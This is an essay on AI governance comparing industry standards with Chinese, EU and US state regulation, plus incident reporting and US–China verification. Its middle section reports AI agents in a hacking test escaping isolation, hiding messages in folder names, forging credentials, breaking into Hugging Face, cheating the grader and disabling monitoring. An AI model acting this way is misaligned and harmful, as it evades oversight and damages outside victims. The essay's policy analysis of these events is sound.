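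Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and Zhipu had not published one when the Seoul deadline passed. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But a published framework shows only that a company has described how it would act. The Chinese commitments are harder for the public to check, though some of them overlap with the national chatbot standard. On those points, Chinese officials may see evidence that outsiders don't when companies register their services. The Seoul commitments involve more restraint, but the milder Chinese ones may have closer backing from a regulator.

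### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a defined threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This is the same problem as in the earlier game about delaying a release.

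Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The strictest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, wasn't possible without government help, and Washington had become less interested in safety rules.

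In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the promise was never as firm as many people believed. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

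Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came round to it, mainly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They still see several drawbacks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying the release anyway probably won't. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Williams and Freund argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

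Anthropic also added obligations to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Outside experts must review the risk reports only in certain cases, so Anthropic is still mostly judging itself. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it had found it could maintain on its own, but gave up the promise that might one day have made it lose its place among the leading companies.

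The policy still leaves some room for cooperation. Anthropic has committed to following some of its recommendations for the industry if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments and countries to harmonise their rules. A Chinese developer could make the same conditional commitment, but neither company would have to act until it had convincing evidence that the other was doing the same. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy. Technical rules need updating, but a company can amend its own rules much more easily than rules it shares with rivals.

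### The supply-chain standard against this record

The 2024 supply-chain standard, AI-STR-03, is weak by these conditions. The WDTA both published it and runs the certification, and the standard has no penalty or named regulator behind it.

The best feature of a shared AI standard is that some of its requirements protect the company that follows them. A bank that verifies a model's signature protects itself, just as a chemical company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant. Companies will probably follow such requirements with little outside pressure once the tools are cheap. Verifying the signature also makes the bank an informed outsider at almost no expense.

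Poisoned training data is more like chemical emissions, because careful cleaning costs the developer money while much of the damage falls on customers, who can't inspect the data. Without penalties, a certificate for claims about training data could easily become a badge like the one the chemical industry's Responsible Care program provided.

AI also lacks the public measurements that exposed the chemical industry's failure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law made factories report their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody has a comparable record of poisoned datasets, stolen weights or backdoored models, so researchers would struggle to tell whether the companies that adopted AI-STR-03 were any safer than the rest.

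### How far reactors and chemicals resemble AI

The discouraging evidence probably applies better to AI than the encouraging evidence does. Responsible Care had detailed codes, signatures from chief executives and a federal emissions database, but it didn't make its members cleaner. A voluntary AI standard with weaker backing is unlikely to do better where restraint is expensive. The early fall in chemical accidents, if it was real, is a reason to be more hopeful about security measures that protect the company paying for them.

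INPO's success is harder to copy. Its members ran similar reactors that changed slowly, so an inspector's advice stayed useful for years. They also mostly didn't compete for customers, so a cautious operator lost little. AI companies do compete for customers, and they replace their models so quickly that a three-year certificate like Responsible Care's could outlast several models.

AI companies have some reason to fear each other's accidents. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, as Bhopal and Three Mile Island did for their industries. But the incidents so far have not put competitors out of business, and companies in the two countries could easily react in opposite ways. After an accident at a Chinese developer, American companies might gain customers, and Washington could use the accident to justify banning more Chinese models. Reactor owners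 could not benefit from each other's accidents in this way, because they all paid into the same insurance and answered to the same commission.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close any American reactor. No authority has similar power over AI labs in both San Francisco and Hangzhou, so a joint standard could have a regulator behind it only if each government enforced it at home.

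## How does state regulation restrain the same risks, and where does it need industry standards?

China, the European Union and several American states already enforce rules on AI developers at home, and all of them rely on technical texts that companies helped to write. China's rules apply mainly when a system launches publicly, the EU's depend mainly on how people will use the system, and California's depend on the size of the model. None of these rules would clearly have covered the best-known AI accident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A draft industry scheme would clearly have covered it, but OpenAI hasn't joined the group behind the scheme.

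### China: tests before a public launch

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the Interim Measures. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that most new public-facing models must pass a series of tests and register with the government before release. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. The tests mostly cover political and social harms, such as deepfakes of leaders, "wrong" statements about Taiwan, or chatbots that make people dependent on them.

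The chatbot standard GB/T 45654-2025 supplies much of the detail. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard is also used in registration, so a company that wants to register has little reason to ignore it. CSET's translation lists 41 drafting organisations, and more than half are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Baidu, Ant, iFlytek and OPPO, all on the list, each supplied a reviewer for the WDTA's application-testing standard in 2024. None of the 41 is a foreign company.

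The committee behind that standard, TC260, has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. It covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. Zhao stresses that this is guidance, which gives outside evaluators no right to enter a lab. China's binding rules therefore deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public rather than with loss of control.

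Zhao also points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public. A Chinese lab could train a dangerous model, test it internally and release the weights, and the registration duty might apply only to whoever later built a chatbot on it. This is a large gap because open-weight models are China's main AI export.

### The EU: a law waiting for its standards

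The EU's AI Act (2024) sorts AI systems largely by use. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The bank's chatbot from the earlier example would probably not count as high-risk while it answered questions about opening hours, but it would if it began to judge who should get a loan.

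The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which includes protection against poisoned training data. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are meant to define that level in harmonised standards, written at the European Commission's request.

The technical standards for the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act are late. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason was that companies had no finished standards for measuring compliance, although legislators had already agreed on the fines.

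The duties on general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, went ahead in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess severe risks, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

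### American states and Washington

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Their developers must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Releasing open weights counts as deployment because the law's definition includes letting others copy or modify a model.

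Breaking these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU's 3 percent penalty would cost the same company $15 million.

SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, so disputes are likely to be about the frameworks' wording. One arose within weeks, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new model release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

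New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can pass them to other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, since private citizens cannot sue under it (IRMI). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that, unlike the other two, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

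Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

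The US government has already controlled model releases without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims licensing. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

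This is the strongest control over releases that any of these governments has shown in public. It is also the hardest for a company to prepare for, because American developers apparently have to guess what would satisfy the Commerce Department, whereas Chinese developers can read the 90 percent pass mark for their chatbots' answers.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The EU links its laws to industry standards through a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that its method meets those requirements. Most companies follow the standard, so the people who write it have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. The WDTA's standards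 don't have this status, and neither does the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, unless the European standards bodies adopt it for this purpose and the Commission accepts it.

A statute can also refer to standards. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as examples. The company has to describe only its approach, but it must also comply with whatever it publishes. If OpenAI wrote that it followed the 2024 supply-chain standard, AI-STR-03, and then didn't, California could seek a penalty even though no regulator had endorsed the standard. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise citing as few standards as possible.

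SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with reporting rules at least as strict as the state law's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal text, and any breach of that text becomes a breach of California law. Federal guidance is not normally binding, but it would bind a company that chose to follow it this way. An industry scheme couldn't qualify directly, but it could if a federal agency such as NIST published an equivalent as guidance.

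Governments can also set requirements through their own contracts, without new legislation. American defence contractors have to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information because the Pentagon writes them into its contracts. For everyone else, the rules are advice. Contractors assessed their own compliance for years, and the Pentagon is now phasing in outside certification, which suggests that it didn't fully trust those assessments. A similar clause could require anyone selling a chatbot to a federal agency to provide an AI bill of materials, the main tool in AI-STR-03. That would probably do more to promote its use than another certification programme, though it would reach only companies that want to sell to the government.

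The last route is litigation. A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and each side can use industry standards as evidence. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, includes a negligence claim among its ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026).

Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, since a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company couldn't defend itself only by showing that its rivals were equally careless, but a published standard would make it much easier to show what a careful company does.

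### Industry rules and state rules compared

| | Industry-led (WDTA standards, SAFE draft) | State-led (China, EU, American states) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Firms that join or seek a certificate | China: providers of public AI services. EU: firms selling into its market. California and New York: developers of the largest models |
| What triggers a duty | A request for certification; under SAFE, an AI system's unauthorised access to someone else's system | Public launch (China), use or model size (EU), model size and serious harm (states) |
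| Who checks | The WDTA or its assessors; SAFE's analysts | Regulators, often from the company's own documents; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalty | Loss of a certificate or of standing | China: no registration, or a suspended service. EU: up to 3 percent of revenue for most breaches. California: up to $1 million per violation |
| Speed of revision | Weeks or months | Usually years, though guidance moves faster |
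| Reach across borders | Wherever members operate | The regulator's own market |
| Risk of capture | High, since firms write the text | Lower for the law, but firms also help to write the standards beneath it |

Industry has moved faster than the state. The Chinese standard began as a technical document in February 2024 and took effect in November 2025. Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and others published a draft of the SAFE reporting scheme two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, though a draft is quicker to produce partly because nobody has to follow it.

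### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model attacks software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the solutions elsewhere. Most of the damage came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. These agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

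OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet and mostly apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions by exploiting an internal service they all used to install software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the service. A team inside OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't understand what was happening.

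On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers closed the known holes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways out. On 10 July one of them collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked it to the attack on 20 July, and the company announced this publicly the next day. In an update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

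The agents gained nothing by it. Many had already obtained the right answers by cheating and carried on because they wrongly assumed the grader would also check how they had found them.

### What each rule would have required

The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft of SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, on 4 August, a week after the alliance began. Members would report any incident in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, as well as certain near misses. They would also preserve evidence such as prompts, credentials and records of the agents' actions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the main deadlines.

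The table below treats every rule as if it had been in force in July and OpenAI had joined the voluntary ones. It counts from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Would the break-in have triggered it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Yes | Confidential report by 24 July, preliminary public report by 19 August, update on repairs by 18 October |
| California's SB 53 | Arguably | Report to the state by 4 August |
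| New York's RAISE Act | Arguably, on a similar definition | Report to the state by 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps | Initial report by 25 July |
| China's generative AI rules | No, because the test wasn't a public service | None |
| AI-STR-03 | Its published summary mentions no duty to report | None |

SB 53 was in force. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these occurred. The remaining clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

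California would have a decent argument under that clause, though a judge could reasonably rule either way. The agents hid messages in folder names and forged administrator credentials, and ExploitGym tests attacks on software, not attempts to fool OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately weakened the safeguards in a hacking test, that breaking through a control isn't deception, and that the attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

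If the clause did apply, the date of discovery would matter as much as the definition. It would be a stretch to say OpenAI "discovered" the incident when its team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, since what the team saw then probably didn't show a raised risk of catastrophe. On that reading, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. SAFE's near-miss category might have covered what the team saw in May. The crash on 4 July would have been another chance to report.

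A report to California also wouldn't have helped the victim, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the company that was attacked. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions that lawmakers see may have trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) noted. SAFE members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.

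Whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the attack depends on which model did what. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It covers models that a company sells in the EU, and OpenAI never sold the research model that led the attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset, which might have been enough to trigger the duty to report. Either way, the Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

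Illinois's audits start in 2028, too late for this case. An auditor might well have asked why one team's observations never reached the security staff, but a yearly audit could easily miss a problem that grew in eight weeks.

The file checks in AI-STR-03 would have caught very little. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers got in partly through a malicious dataset that exploited unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploads. Hugging Face verified its own published packages and found them clean, so a bank that compared fingerprints would have correctly found nothing wrong. A bill of materials wouldn't have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's package service either, because nobody knew about it, though it would have helped other users of the same software afterwards.

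The standard's calls for zero trust and continuous monitoring were more relevant. OpenAI gave isolated agents access to a service that could itself reach the internet, and zero trust is meant to remove that kind of inherited trust. But OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, and an assessor working from documents would probably have agreed.

None of the reporting rules would have stopped the attack, since OpenAI made the connection only after it was over. Frontier Model Forum (2026), the labs' own safety group, distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing information about the agents' message board in June might have led other companies to look for one in their own systems. In mid-July Hugging Face needed a quicker response, from someone at OpenAI who could recognise the attack and stop it.

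### Why companies might stay out of SAFE

By early August the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google weren't among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Two of those three had just had the kind of accident that SAFE is meant to address. One was Anthropic, which disclosed on 31 July that a misconfigured test had given three of its models internet access and that one attack had spread to the systems of a real security company. Under SAFE's draft, believing that an environment is simulated doesn't remove the duty to report.

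Under its own disclosure process, OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve third parties, and these are the cases outsiders most need to hear about.

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and told Australia on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. Even if OpenAI had found the breach on the last day of August, SAFE's four-business-day deadline would have passed on 4 September. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, since nobody seems to have been hurt. Chris Lehane of OpenAI conceded in The Straits Times'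 *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company should have been much faster.

Companies also have a good legal reason to keep quiet, because SAFE offers no protection from lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not a breach of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. His complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that its agents had disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which would make company lawyers hesitant about volunteering similar reports.

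OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. This argument resembles the tugboat owners' defence. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given a test environment the state considers flawed and poorly supervised. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide what counts as a properly isolated test without an agreed standard.

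### What each approach does better

Industry rules describe technical failures better than state regulation does. The victim of the attack helped write SAFE, and its trigger is unauthorised access to someone else's system, which an engineer can recognise on the day. California's law uses deaths and billions of dollars in damage as its triggers. These are easy to defend politically but leave out most of the accidents that might warn of a catastrophe. An industry scheme can also include companies in several countries without a treaty. SAFE would invite government agencies too, but only as observers without control.

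State rules bind companies that would rather stay out of voluntary standards. The chemical industry's experience suggests that promises without penalties change little where restraint is expensive, and it is expensive to isolate a hacking test properly. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls after the attack. A government can also compel companies to provide evidence. Lehane said that OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data, and no industry body could make a company hand over even a small part of that.

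Washington's withdrawal of Anthropic's models was quick and effective, but a government that can remove a product without published criteria can also do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Chinese regulators test for political content along with real hazards. Published technical standards would also help with this problem, because a developer could show that it had met them and a court could ask why that wasn't enough.

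Regulation works best for setting who must report, how soon, to whom, and what happens if they don't. Engineers are better placed to decide which records to keep, what a report should contain and how to test whether an environment is isolated. If an industry standard covers these details, they can be updated every year without a vote in the legislature.

Aviation combines confidential reporting with regulation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's confidential reporting system for flight safety as a model. American law separately requires operators to report accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days. SAFE copies the confidential reporting but not the legal duty to report or the protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems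 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

Applied to AI, that would mean a legal duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system within a few days, and a protected channel for near misses. Protection could cover what companies volunteer about the events leading up to an accident, but it shouldn't cover the accident itself, or companies could escape liability by reporting it. OpenAI might then have had a reason to write up what its team saw in May.

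Lehane said that OpenAI supports reporting rules in law and, eventually, international standards. He added that governments disagree about how much a company should investigate before reporting an incident. SAFE's staged deadlines, with a short notice first and a fuller account later, are a reasonable answer. With a common format, reports could also be shared through the new US–China incident channel.

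A shared incident-reporting format could enter both countries' rules without either government accepting the authority of the other's regulator. China has already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and California can accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules. The most advanced candidate is the OECD's common reporting framework. According to *When it comes to AI incidents*, ISO and the European body ETSI are considering it as a basis for standards, but it doesn't yet handle cybersecurity incidents well enough for security specialists to adopt it. It would have to handle them better before it could describe the incident at Hugging Face.

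## Could each side check that the other keeps to a shared standard?

A shared format for incident reports helps only if each side believes the other fills it in honestly. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks AI agreements with China can't offer that assurance. In September 2026 he told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. Contrasting the situation with the Cold War, he said, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A social media account linked to Chinese state media had a similar doubt about the Americans and wanted Washington to show first that safety rules bind its own companies.

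Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, which is probably the hardest promise to check. In May he had been more open to narrower agreements. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported that he thought the two countries might agree on cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI. Trump has been optimistic about checking whether countries comply with the ban on biological weapons. In September 2025 he told the UN that his administration would help enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) recounts. The treaty that bans these weapons has never had inspectors, and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory.

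### What a buyer or tester can check

A bank in Ohio can verify a Hangzhou developer's signature on a model file without anyone's permission. For an open-weight model, the check reveals nothing to a rival, who can already download the file.

The bill of materials is harder to check and reveals more. A program can confirm that the required fields are filled in and that the developer signed the document, but not that the contents are true. An honest list would also show competitors which datasets and suppliers the developer uses. A Chinese company that had trained on Claude's answers would have to admit it, leave it out or stay away from the scheme. If the company left it out, its signature would still have some value, because a customer who later discovered the omission could prove who had made the false statement.

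Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour. Suppose laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco each send 1,000 fresh prompts to a model that fails 5 percent of the time. By chance alone, each laboratory's result could be 1.4 percentage points too high or too low, and the two results could differ by almost 2 points. If the pass mark were exactly 5 percent, the laboratories would often disagree about whether the model passed, even if neither had cheated. A joint standard therefore has to specify how large a difference is acceptable.

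Most such tests expose little sensitive information, but the most important ones can expose a lot. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need expert questions and some idea of the right answers. They also need to get the model to perform as well as it can, and the techniques for this can make any model stronger. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. A full record of a model's failures would also give attackers a list of prompts that work.

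A Chinese laboratory testing an American model would also need an account, and the company would have to agree not to block it or give it altered answers.

### Inside the company

A buyer can't see whether a company tested a model for six weeks, or how many employees can copy its weights. An auditor inside the building could look at records and question staff, though a company can write records to satisfy the auditor. A rival's auditor would learn about unreleased models, security weaknesses and perhaps which engineers to recruit. Neither government is likely to allow such access, so the auditor would have to come from the company's own country or from a third one that both accept.

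Writing a checkable promise is hard even between a government and its own companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement", which only states a belief, so no company can break it. The companies do commit to meeting regularly to write standards, and those standards could be worded more firmly.

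Employees are another source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates protected whistleblowing and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible within a year, with the interviews held in neutral places and safety guaranteed. Both reveal less than an inspection, at least if the questions stay narrow, but how well they would work is uncertain. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that states could pay whistleblowers, but concedes that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Whistleblowing would also be far riskier for an engineer in Hangzhou than for one in San Francisco.

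### Training

Sacks's objection is strongest for training. Inspectors can examine aircraft and uranium enrichment plants, but they can't tell what a data centre is computing by walking through it. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised this difficulty about an international framework that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed in July.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what checking would involve. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors must confirm that a state has accurately described the computing it declares, and that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere.

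A developer could keep a sealed record of each training run it had declared, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and check whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, repeating 20 would catch at least one false interval about 64 percent of the time, and repeating 60 would do so about 95 percent of the time. Power meters could show whether the data centre had used much more electricity than the declared work needed.

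Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, any of which could in principle work alone. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The human layers could start with little preparation, but the technical ones still have unsolved problems, and a determined cheat could get around them. For example, a developer might design code and data to fool a check that repeats the training. China would also have good reason to distrust security features in American chips.

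The sealed record contains almost everything a rival would want to steal, including the code, the data and the model. Inspectors would need a small computing cluster that both sides had secured, and software that reported only whether the work matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system could examine the secret material and release only the verdict, and estimates that this is one to four years away. Power meter readings would reveal much less secret information, but they are also much weaker evidence. Fine-tuning and most distillation use far fewer chips, so a developer could do both without falling under these checks.

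### How much checking is enough?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) answers Sacks's objection by proposing a less demanding goal. She argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. In the earlier game about delaying a release, a penalty slightly above 1 was enough to deter a firm from shipping early if the penalty was certain. If the other side noticed only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

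The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body against money laundering, whose members review each other's laws and enforcement. The FATF can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks become more careful with customers from a listed country, which is expensive for that country. The FATF has never listed the United States or China, so its record is weak evidence of whether either would accept such a penalty.

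She also proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a jump in how much AI research AI does by itself or a sudden increase in computing. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified work. This is a better target than a general limit on the pace of AI development, though several of the signs are visible only from inside the lab.

### The risks of studying safety together

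Someone has to invent and test these checks before they can be used, and rivals may hesitate to do that together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere or help the rival more than oneself. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. The paper then looks at four areas of work.

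| Area | Their judgment | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification methods | Easier | A partner learns about chips and data centres, or plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Easier | A country steers the text to suit its own firms |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Harder | A partner misuses it or tampers with it |
| Evaluations of models | Harder | Methods for testing dangerous abilities help to build them |

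The ranking rests on the group's reasoning rather than on measurements, and it covers research and drafting, not inspection. Chinese and American engineers could safely publish a shared method for measuring a data centre's power use while each government refused to let the other's inspectors in. During the Cold War, though, joint American and Soviet research on ways to verify nuclear tests helped later arms control agreements. In the early 1960s Washington also shared with Moscow basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

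Among possible protocols, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. Companies could agree on what a secure system must do without revealing their own security arrangements, as countries already do with ISO's standard for cryptographic modules. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that states could capture the standards process. They think the World Trade Organization's preference for international standards has given Chinese actors cover to make foreign companies in China follow ITU standards that Chinese firms had promoted, though they consider this an exception.

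One proposed remedy for planted flaws is to develop verification tools in the open and pay outsiders who find bugs. WAPI's secret algorithm is a good argument for this approach.

The ranking is awkward for anyone who wants common tests of dangerous abilities, because the tests that would matter most are the riskiest to work on together. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in cooperating on tests for false or biased content, or on tests of how well a monitoring system works.

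### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Both China and the United States take part in such a system for electrical goods, the CB Scheme of the IEC, the international body for electrical standards. A company in Shenzhen can send a phone charger to a member laboratory, which tests it against the international safety standard and any extra national requirements the company asks it to cover. A Chinese certification body then issues a test certificate. An American certifier can use that certificate and the laboratory's report to grant its own safety mark, usually without repeating the tests. The scheme works largely because members inspect each other's laboratories.

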